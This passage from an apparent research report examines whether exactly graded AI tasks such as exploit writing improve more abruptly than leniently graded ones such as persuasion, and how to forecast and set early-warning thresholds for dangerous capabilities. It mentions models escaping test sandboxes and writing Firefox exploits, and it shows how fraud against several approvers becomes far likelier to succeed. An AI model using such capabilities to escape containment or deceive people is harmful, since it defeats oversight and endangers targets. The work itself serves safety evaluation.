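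A fair comparison would follow the same models, with the same budgets, on exactly graded and leniently graded tasks of similar difficulty. Both sets of tasks should also have a similar spread of difficulty, because mixing easy and hard tasks makes the average score change more gradually. Ideally, researchers would grade every answer both ways, because the choice of grading alone can create or hide a jump. The available studies meet only some of these conditions, so they could reveal a large and consistent effect of exactness but not a small one.

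### Giving the same models more computing time

The UK's AI Security Institute ran one of the broadest comparisons. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied *inference compute*, the computation a model uses while working on a task, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They covered 12 models and seven benchmarks, but tested only two models on all seven. They tested six models on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, all with the same harness. These six were three generations each of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026.

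Each model made five attempts per task under each of two conditions. In one, the model learned only that the software had saved its answer. In the other, it learned whether the answer was correct, or what the answer scored if the task gave partial credit. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the software ended the attempt if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

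Four of the five benchmarks used pass-or-fail scores. In the fifth, HealthBench, a second language model marks medical replies against criteria written by doctors. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the level evaluators typically use. Where typical budgets vary, the gain is measured from the highest. The last column converts each gain to a common scale by assuming steady improvement across the range.

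| Benchmark | Score | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | Pass-or-fail | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Pass-or-fail | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Pass-or-fail | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | Pass-or-fail | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
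| HealthBench (medical replies) | Graded | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on HealthBench improved least, even though its budget grew more than 600-fold. But scores on SWE-Bench Pro, where code must pass every test, also improved very little. Gains vary far more among the pass-or-fail benchmarks than they do between SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. At the largest budget, models solved about two-thirds of the tasks on both SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, so SWE-Bench Pro's small gain was not simply a result of being closer to the maximum score.

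The institute had also tested models on 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which an agent must break into a practice system to find hidden text. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the 32-step cyber range, which gave credit for each completed step, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. So extra computing time can also improve results on an exact task when the scoring gives partial credit.

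McFadyen and colleagues suspect the important factor is whether a task lets a model make good use of extra time, for example by running tools, checking its work or trying another approach. A model working on code or a hacking puzzle can do all of these. On HealthBench, the models had no tools, and nearly every attempt ended because the model kept repeating its answer, so the models almost never used up their budget.

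A lack of tools can't be the whole explanation, because the models had none on Humanity's Last Exam either. The same language model marked both tests, yet performance on the exam rose by 8.3 points even without feedback. HealthBench may depend more on what a model already knows, or the marking may miss improvements. McFadyen and colleagues leave both possibilities open and warn that another harness might produce larger gains.

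They also compared successive generations of models, which tests the hypothesis more directly. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two separate attempts solved it. For HealthBench, they had to choose a pass mark and used the median score. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis. The estimated effect was largest on FrontierMath and the hacking puzzles and smallest on SWE-Bench Pro, followed by HealthBench, so exactly graded tasks were again at both ends of the range. The FrontierMath result rests on only twelve problems, some of which may have been in the newer models' training data.

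### One medical test with different pass marks

HealthBench results show how much the pass mark matters. No answer scored a perfect 1, so every model would have a success rate of zero if only perfect answers counted. With the pass mark at the median score of 0.38, the average success rate was 50% when a model used its whole budget on one long attempt, and 78% when it divided the same budget among ten separate attempts and at least one had to pass.

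This was the largest gain from separate attempts on any of the five benchmarks. Dividing the budget the same way added less than three points on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath. Yet HealthBench gained the least from longer attempts, so a researcher who tried only one way of using the extra compute could reach the wrong conclusion about medical answers in general.

However, the 78% counts the best of ten attempts, and a patient would not know which reply was best. McFadyen and colleagues found a related problem within single attempts. When models received no feedback, counting only their first or last answer instead of their best lowered success on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. There was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct answer kept it.

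Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting the model answer repeatedly raised success by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was correct and by 9 points when it wasn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 and 13 points. Both tests are graded pass or fail, so grading can't explain why feedback helped more on one than the other. One likely reason is that an agent writing code can already learn a lot by running the code, while a model answering an exam question has no other way to find out whether it is right.

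### Programs that almost work

Code allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can count both the tests that a program passes and the programs that pass every test. Suppose one model's programs fail an average of five tests out of 2,001, and the next model's fail an average of one. The share of tests passed would rise only from 99.75% to 99.95%, but if failures were independent, the share of programs that pass every test would rise from 0.7% to 37%. In practice, one fault often causes several failures, so the actual rise would probably be smaller.

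Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, comes close to this example. An agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, and the new version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including hidden ones. The 25 programs range from small utilities to software that would take a person months to rebuild.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one of them, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines called gotree, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the same work would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed all of the 2,001 tests except one involving a rarely used command for editing dates. They would score zero under strict pass-or-fail grading, although most users would never notice the fault.

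Pass-or-fail scoring can make a program an exact task even when its users would tolerate the error. *ProgramBench* (2026), which had nine models rebuild programs from scratch, reports both this score and the share of tests passed. It warns that a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw, and it found that the share of tests passed does not reliably match the share of the program that works. Ten tests might all check the same easy function while one test covers the program's main purpose.

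Progress on MirrorCode has been fairly steady for such a strict test. The best model at launch, Opus 4.7, scored 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the developers' estimate that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. By that estimate, the top score less than doubled in a year, even though every output had to match.

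The programs vary greatly in size, so this average doesn't show that progress on each one was gradual. Models may also have seen the original source code during training. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others they seemed to remember. Memorization is therefore probably not the main reason agents succeeded, but it may have raised some scores.

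### Persuasion and emotional support

Persuasive writing is one of the clearest examples of a leniently graded task. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages on ten US political issues, then measured how the messages affected the opinions of almost 26,000 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size.

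Most of the larger models' advantage came from writing coherent, on-topic messages, which is close to a minimum requirement. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the effect of model size was no longer statistically significant. Even a leniently graded task may require basic competence before an imperfect output has any value. The best models already had that competence, so greater size gave them little further advantage.

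*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found a somewhat different result for conversations. It tested 19 models with about 77,000 people, and each tenfold increase in model scale added about 1.6 percentage points of attitude change. Training models specifically to persuade mattered more, raising their persuasiveness by up to 51%. Neither study found a sudden rise in persuasion with scale, but both used models from before Mythos Preview, so they can't show whether persuasion improved sharply at the same time as exploit writing.

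Behaviour on leniently graded tasks can change abruptly when training changes. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models score 49 models on nine measures of emotional support. The score for listening without rushing to give advice fell by 2.4 points on a ten-point scale between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, while the average of all nine scores fell by only 0.3.

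GPT-5 still had the ability. When the researchers told it to listen instead of solving the problem, its score rose by 3.5 points, to above GPT-4.1's usual level. The recovery was smaller but still clear when two other models did the judging. The drop was therefore an abrupt change in how GPT-5 usually behaved, and it appeared on a graded score.

The paper is less useful for judging how unusual such changes are, because its counts conflict. It reports that 25 of 26 changes between generations stayed within one point on this measure, but it also reports six rises of more than two points.

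### Do exact benchmarks have steeper curves?

A broader approach is to compare how quickly scores on many benchmarks rise as models become more capable in general. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assigned each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, using this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

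A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Going from 20% to 80% requires a capability increase of 2.77 divided by the slope, so the increase is smaller on benchmarks with higher slopes. If exact grading made progress abrupt, exactly graded benchmarks would tend to have higher slopes.

Epoch AI uses the same formula for its Capabilities Index, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two fitted slopes as an example. The benchmarks have the same estimated difficulty but different slopes:

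| Benchmark | What earns credit | Slope | Index points from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | An exactly correct solution to a visual puzzle | 0.21 | About 13 |
| WeirdML | Accurate predictions by a program that the model writes | 0.08 | About 35 |

Ho and colleagues estimated a rate of progress equal to roughly 13 points a year on this scale. At that pace, leading models would take about one year to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and more than two and a half years on WeirdML. This fits the hypothesis, but Epoch AI chose the two benchmarks to illustrate a difference in slopes, not to test the effect of exactness.

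Other benchmarks show that slopes can differ greatly even when the scoring is the same. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Both give credit only for a correct final answer. When models with similar index values are averaged, scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 20 index points on GSM8K and about 10 on the mock AIME. The slopes of these two exactly graded benchmarks therefore differ by a factor of about 2, compared with 2.6 for ARC-AGI and WeirdML.

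The likely reason is that a slope largely reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty, as *A benchmark is a sensor* explains. A benchmark of exactly graded tasks can therefore have a gentle slope, and a set of very similar, leniently graded tasks can have a steep one.

A better test would compare slopes across all the benchmarks in the index and account for how much the questions in each vary in difficulty. The index now covers 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, including ExploitBench and a test of creative writing. But most of the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used count correct answers or completed tasks, so the comparison would have relatively few graded scores.

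### Training priorities and ceilings

Models might also progress faster on exact tasks because they are trained more on them, since many of these tasks can be checked automatically. Ho and colleagues found some signs of such specialization. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected from its general capability on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. Several Claude models did worse than expected on a test that involves recognizing places in photographs.

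They also tested whether models do better on benchmarks that developers care about, by comparing benchmarks for which a major developer had published its own results with benchmarks for which none had. Models appeared slightly more capable on the published ones, by about two and a half months of progress. But random divisions of the benchmarks produced a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time.

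This is weak evidence against a training effect, because both groups contained many tasks that software can check. A developer that trained heavily on code would improve on coding benchmarks in both groups, so the test could miss a large difference between code and persuasion.

Score ceilings can also make leniently graded tasks look smoother than they are, because near a ceiling a large improvement in the model may add only a few points. Most of the leading models that Huang and colleagues listed averaged above 9 out of 10 for emotional support, which leaves little room for a jump. Pass-or-fail tests have ceilings too, especially when some of their answer keys are wrong. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's main set, and rescales its scores to allow for them.

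Emotional conversations are also hard to grade because people often disagree about what makes one good. Huang and colleagues cite a typical correlation of only about 0.45 between human raters. A real jump in quality would therefore be harder to detect from such ratings than from tests of whether a program runs.

The comparison is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Persuasion and medical answers have shown no rise like the one in exploit writing, but they also differ from it in how models are trained and how results are checked and measured. Exactness alone does not seem to be enough to produce an abrupt rise, because on other exactly graded tasks, scores on SWE-Bench Pro improved little with more computing time and scores on MirrorCode rose steadily.

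### Tolerant tasks with all-or-nothing results

A leniently graded task can also have an all-or-nothing outcome. A fraudulent message can succeed despite several weak sentences, but each reader either believes it or doesn't. Progress can still be gradual across a large audience, because readers differ in how easily they are fooled, so a slightly better message deceives slightly more of them.

The effect is different when a fraudster must deceive several particular people. Suppose a payment needs approval from five employees who judge the fraudster's message independently. If the message has a 20% chance of deceiving each one, all five will approve the payment 0.03% of the time. If the chance rises to 80%, all five will approve it 33% of the time. A fourfold increase in the chance of deceiving each employee therefore makes the fraud about a thousand times as likely to succeed.

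Small errors in the writing matter no more than before, but the fraud as a whole is now an exact task with five steps. Real employees might discuss the message or share blind spots, so their decisions would not be fully independent. Even so, an experiment that measured only the average effect on individual readers could show steady progress while the chance of deceiving the whole group rose steeply.

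## Forecasting when an exact capability will arrive

Developers and governments need time to prepare for a dangerous capability, so they want to know roughly when it will arrive. They can make three kinds of forecast. A score forecast predicts a future model's result on a named test. A date forecast predicts when some model will cross a chosen threshold, so it also depends on how soon companies train new models. A harm forecast predicts when the capability will harm people, which also depends on who can use the model, what they want to do with it and how well their targets are defended. Mythos Preview crossed a threshold in exploit writing in April 2026, but Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, so someone who had forecast that date correctly would still have known little about when attackers would have the same ability.

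### Success rates of smaller models

The most direct method is to test smaller models on the task, fit a curve to their success rates and extend it to a larger model. The best-known example is OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4, which it described in the model's technical report in 2023. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted its results on HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth as much compute. It used the formula

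−(average of ln p) = αC^(−k)

where p is the success rate on each problem, C is training compute, and α and k are constants. In the compounding formula, −ln p is the average number of fatal mistakes per attempt, so OpenAI was in effect assuming that mistakes fall as a power of compute.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate or nearly accurate for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

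This was a success on an exact task, but the method needs smaller models that sometimes succeed. If none of them solves a problem, the measured success rate is zero, which has no logarithm to extrapolate. A new dangerous capability is likely to start out that way. Repeated sampling can reveal some very low success rates, as Hu and colleagues showed, but not a rate of one in a billion.

The formula also predicts the average logarithm of a model's success rates, which differs from the share of problems it will solve. If a model always solves one problem and solves another 1% of the time, its average success rate is about 50%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a rate of 10%. The curve describes models trained in the same way, so reinforcement learning on checked answers can move a model far off it.

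### From loss to task success

Another method is to predict a future model's training loss, then use existing models to estimate the success rate at that loss. Loss is easier to predict than task success. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after *pretraining*, the stage in which it learns to predict text.

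When a task requires exact output, a small error in the predicted loss can cause a large error in the predicted success rate. If the task requires one particular text of L tokens, the chance that a model writes it is exp(−L × loss), where the loss is the average over those tokens. If the predicted loss is off by 0.01, the predicted success rate is off by a factor of 2.7 for a text of 100 tokens and about 22,000 for a text of 1,000. A real exploit can take many forms, so the error should be smaller in practice. But a forecaster usually knows only the loss on ordinary text or code, and the few tokens that decide whether an exploit works barely affect that average.

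Mapping loss to success is also difficult before any model has succeeded. Du and colleagues could locate a threshold at a loss of about 2.2 because some of their models had already fallen below it. If every model's loss had been above 2.2, their scores would have stayed at chance and not shown where the threshold was.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of its own code. The figures show how unreliable the mapping from loss to capability can be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Within that period, the time horizon on METR's software tasks rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The gains came mostly from post-training, which this loss does not measure. Lorica (2026), in *The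 Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Two broad capability indices showed no such acceleration. METR's tentative explanation, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

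The acceleration is over calendar time, so loss may still fall smoothly with compute. But a forecast that extended the earlier pace over the nine months after February would have predicted a fall of about 0.02, and the actual fall was closer to 0.12. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

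### Scores on other benchmarks

Forecasters can also use the difficulties and slopes in Epoch AI's index to predict success on one test from results on others. This works well for benchmarks on which many models have scored above zero and below the maximum.

For a new exact task, the forecaster has to guess the slope, and the date depends heavily on it. Suppose the best model succeeds 1% of the time. Reaching 50% would take about 22 index points with the slope that Epoch AI gives for the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI, and about 57 with the slope for WeirdML. At 13 points a year, that means either 20 months or more than four years. If no model has succeeded yet, the difficulty is also unknown, and the failures only show that it is above some minimum.

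A general index also doesn't capture obstacles specific to one task. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview differed modestly on CyberGym but much more on Firefox exploits, where one stage had blocked Opus 4.6.

Using benchmarks to forecast practical work adds another source of error. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from Epoch AI's index with horizons based on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. The gap may be smaller for exploits, because an exploit test can run the same software an attacker would target, while company research tasks are often vague and hard to grade.

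### Training weaker models on the task

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) proposes a way to forecast an ability while every available model is still at chance. *Fine-tuning* means giving a finished model extra training on examples of one task. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more examples make it appear in weaker models still. They fitted a curve, which they call an emergence law, to this relationship and extended it back to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. This let them estimate how strong a model must be to show the ability without fine-tuning.

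They tested the method on four benchmarks where larger models had already shown the ability, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require an exact final answer. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would succeed. They also applied the method to APPS, a set of hard programming problems, to show how it might work for more complex abilities.

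A fourfold increase in compute may be less than the gap between two generations of models. The method also needs many solved examples, which are scarce for a task that few people can do. To forecast exploits, a developer would have to collect working attacks and train a model on them, which creates some of the danger the developer is trying to forecast. The emergence law predicts when prompting alone will be enough, so a developer that trains its next model with reinforcement learning on checked code could get the ability earlier than the law predicts.

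### Time-horizon trends

A time-horizon forecast extends the exponential trend in the best models' horizons to estimate when AI will complete half the tasks of a given length.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give METR's figures for November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the previous set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is why METR needed new ones.

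Estimates for cybersecurity vary more:

- Peters (2025) found in June 2025 that the best models had a 50% horizon of only 6 minutes, doubling about every five months.
- The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a later study by Lyptus Research. It put Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours, with a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.
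- AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a stricter standard of 80% success and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and shortened it to 4.7 months the following February.

AISI could not reliably estimate time horizons for the strongest models it tested after that. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate horizons at all.

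The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such errors are most likely for long tasks. When METR updated its task set in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026).

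### From 1% to 50% success

A time-horizon trend can be turned into a forecast for a task on which models rarely succeed. Under the constant failure rate that Ord first proposed, an agent's success rate on a task of length t is

success rate = 2^(−t/H)

where H is its time horizon. At 1% success, the task is 6.6 times as long as the horizon, because 2^(−6.6) is about 0.01. At 50%, the task and the horizon are equally long. The horizon must therefore grow 6.6-fold, which is 2.7 doublings. At 3.6 months each, this takes about ten months. For example, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have a 1% chance on a task of about 180 hours, and a model released ten months later would have an even chance.

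The forecast changes considerably with the assumed shape of the curve. The table compares METR's current doubling time with AISI's February estimate for cyber tasks.

| How success falls with task length | Doublings from 1% to 50% | At 3.6 months each | At 4.7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate rises in proportion to time spent (k = 2) | 1.4 | 5 months | 6 months |
| Constant failure rate | 2.7 | 10 months | 13 months |
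| Average slope in METR's data | 7.7 | 28 months | 36 months |

The last row describes average success over a varied set of tasks, so it probably gives too late a date for a single exploit. It also depends on a part of the curve that METR's data barely constrain. METR (2026) cautions that it does not fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so even its 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% estimate. A 1% figure depends even more on the curve's assumed shape.

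Success also varies between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so the length of an exploit task alone would not show which group it falls into.

Whatever the shape, a smooth trend allows little change in a short time. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 1.5-fold in two months. With a constant failure rate, that growth raises a success rate of 1% to about 4%. For the success rate to reach 50% in two months, the horizon would have to double every 22 days.

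On the Firefox test, success rose from 0.8% with Opus 4.6 to 72.4% with Mythos Preview, announced two months later. The same calculation would have predicted 14 months for this rise. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, success rose from 8.8% to 52.4% in eight weeks, while the prediction was seven months. The calculation assumes that failures are spread evenly through the work, but most failures on Firefox came at one stage. A trend fitted to many tasks can't show when a model will get past a particular obstacle. It also averages over releases, so it will miss a jump when a company introduces a much stronger line of models.

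### Forecasts within a single training run

A developer might instead watch for signs of an ability while a model is in training. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether such signs can predict when an ability will jump, and how often they give false alarms.

Howe began with 466 training runs of small networks that first memorized their examples and learned the general rule much later. A forecast that combined several internal measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps before the jump to the general rule, or 60% of that delay, with no false alarms on the runs used to check for them. The forecast stopped working when Howe changed the training method in ways that altered the usual link between those measurements and the jump.

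The language-model experiments used 30 copies of a two-layer model that differed only in their random seeds. At some point between steps 5,650 and 7,400, each model abruptly acquired *induction*, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Induction relies on a component that looks back at the previous token, and each model formed this component first. Its appearance gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training time. Training loss predicted the order in which the models would acquire induction equally well, but it gave only 50 steps' warning, by which time the jump had practically begun.

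Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on new runs. The predicted interval contained the actual time in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. In further experiments, halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the warning and the jump, so adding a fixed number of steps to the warning would not work in general. A proportional rule, in which the ability arrives at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning appeared, did better and held in all five runs of a third blind test. Five successes are encouraging, but a rule that worked only 60% of the time would still succeed in all five runs about 8% of the time.

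To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. In one artificial language, the warning component was useful for another purpose, and the simple alarm went off in all ten runs with such models. An alarm that also required early signs in the model's behaviour avoided this. Across all 33 runs where induction was impossible, alarms suited to each language gave no false warnings, but a false-alarm rate of up to about 9% is still plausible.

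This is good evidence that some sudden abilities are predictable, but it covers only one simple ability in very small models. Researchers already knew which component comes before induction, and nobody has identified an equivalent for exploit writing. A frontier developer also trains each large model once, so it can't calibrate an alarm on 30 copies. Even a reliable alarm would give notice only after the training run had begun.

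### How past forecasts turned out

Several dated forecasts of coding and cyber ability can now be compared with later results. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicted a score of 85% on the software-repair test SWE-bench by the end of August 2025. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion thread by the LessWrong user tdo, noted that month that the best score was about 75%, up from 64% when the scenario came out. The score had risen about half as much as predicted.

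In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), ryan_greenblatt recalls a scenario in which reinforcement learning would raise the time horizon METR measures to 8 hours by August 2025. He had found the arguments for such fast progress reasonably compelling, but GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In February, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra decided the forecast was much too low and raised it to over 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is closer to the original forecast, although the new tasks make the comparison uncertain.

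The table adds two simple extrapolations of published trends.

| Forecast | Expected | Later result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench, August 2025 | 85% | About 75% | 10 points too high |
| ryan_greenblatt's fast scenario, METR horizon, August 2025 | 8 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes | 3.5 times too high |
| METR's 2019–2025 trend, extended from March 2025 to November 2026 | 7 hours | Up to 27 hours | About 4 times too low |
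| Peters's cyber trend, extended from June 2025 to February 2026 | 18 minutes | About 3 hours | About 10 times too low |
| Cotra in January 2026, METR horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | Up to 27 hours by November | Close |
| Cotra in March 2026, METR horizon, end of 2026 | Over 100 hours | Up to 27 hours by November | Almost 4 times too high so far |

The forecasts erred in both directions, and even a fourfold error in a horizon is only two doublings, or about seven months at the latest pace. The cyber comparison is the least reliable, because Peters and Lyptus Research used different tests and Peters gave each model only one attempt. All six forecasts concern averages over many tasks, and none named a particular exploit task or bottleneck. Even if all six had been correct, they would not show that forecasters can predict a jump like the one on Firefox.

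In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues forecast access to models at the level of Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. The open-weight model that wrote Firefox exploits in October came slightly earlier than that range, but those exploits do not show that it matched Mythos Preview in general.

Forecasts of harm are harder to check. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated within months (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). The warning, as quoted, gives neither a probability nor a number of attacks, so later events could hardly prove it wrong. A checkable version might give the chance that AI-written exploits will compromise more than a stated number of organizations by a stated date. Investigators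 would still have to establish which attacks had used AI, and the warning could prevent some of the harm by leading organizations to improve their defences.

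## Designing tests that give early warning

An early-warning evaluation succeeds if safeguards are ready by the time a model has the dangerous capability, so even an accurate test fails if it detects the capability only once the model has it. Designers therefore need to define two levels of performance. At the *dangerous level*, a model could cause serious harm without further safeguards. The developer starts to respond at a lower *alarm level*. The gap between the two is the *safety margin*.

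### How wide the margin must be

In the worst case, a developer's models pass the alarm level the day after a test. Nobody notices until the next test, and the response takes further time. If progress is steady, the margin has to cover both delays:

safety margin ≥ rate of progress × (time between tests + time to respond)

The table applies this to an exact task for which the dangerous level is a 50% success rate. It measures progress by time horizon, which doubles every 4.7 months for cyber tasks (AISI's February estimate) or every 3.6 months for software tasks (METR's newer estimate). The calculations assume that an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task.

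| Time between tests plus response time | Doubling time | Required margin in time horizon | Success rate at the alarm level | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4.7 months | 1.3-fold | 39% | 6 |
| 6 months | 4.7 months | 2.4-fold | 19% | 15 |
| 6 months | 3.6 months | 3.2-fold | 11% | 26 |
| 12 months | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 1.7% | 174 |
| 12 months | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 0.09% | about 3,200 |

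A developer that can test and respond within two months can wait until the model succeeds on more than a third of its attempts. One that needs a year may have to act when the model succeeds on fewer than one attempt in a thousand, a rate that only a very large test would detect. Responding faster therefore reduces testing costs.

Assuming steady progress is optimistic, because developers release models one at a time and capability can jump between releases. The margin also has to be wider than the largest plausible step from one tested model to the next. On the Firefox test, one such step cut the average number of fatal mistakes by a factor of fifteen.

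The level of capability that counts as dangerous can also change. The Frontier Model Forum's industry report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes clear cyber thresholds as inherently difficult to set because new vulnerabilities keep emerging while developers patch old ones. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that developers' thresholds are based on what a model can do, which is only the source of the risk. They propose estimating how many attackers there are, how often each one attacks, how likely each step of an attack is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. A dangerous level could then be defined as a test score above which expected damage exceeds a stated sum. Most of these estimates come from expert judgement, since there is little data on harm caused with AI.

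### Intermediate steps and supplied steps

A capability ladder can show progress while the rate of full success is still zero, as ExploitBench did for most models. The rungs are most useful around the steps that limit attackers. Murray and colleagues describe work by Mikel Rodriguez and others, who looked for bottlenecks in cyberattacks, defined as steps that take at least a tenth of an attack's total resources. They then measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps. A ladder with many rungs on easy steps and none near a bottleneck would produce a rising score that is a poor predictor of full success.

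A ladder of tasks can miss a model that completes the hardest ones in a way the designers didn't think of. Evaluators can also wait too long to test harder tasks if they first expect models to complete easier ones reliably. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about 50% of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. By the time models reached 50%, the institute had already tested one that could complete some expert-level tasks.

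Evaluators can also give the model the hardest step and test whether it can do the rest. If it can, only that step is missing, and the next model or a skilled accomplice might supply it. The Firefox test partly works this way, because the models start from crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found.

ExploitBench could measure the final step of an exploit on many more bugs if evaluators supplied the sandbox escape in a closed test environment. GPT-5.5 escaped the sandbox on two bugs and completed neither exploit, which is too little evidence to judge its skill at the final step. Supplying the escape would not show when a model will learn to escape by itself, and the supplied solution might contain hints that make the remaining work easier.

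### DeepMind's estimates of low success rates

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate success rates too low to measure directly.

The *milestone method* divides a task into stages and tests each one separately, giving the agent a correct solution to the earlier stages. Multiplying the stages' success rates gives an estimate for the whole task. Suppose a task has four stages and the agent succeeds at each 10% of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.01%, so an evaluator would need about 30,000 full attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. With 100 attempts at each stage, or 400 shorter attempts in total, the evaluator would see about ten successes per stage and could estimate the same rate.

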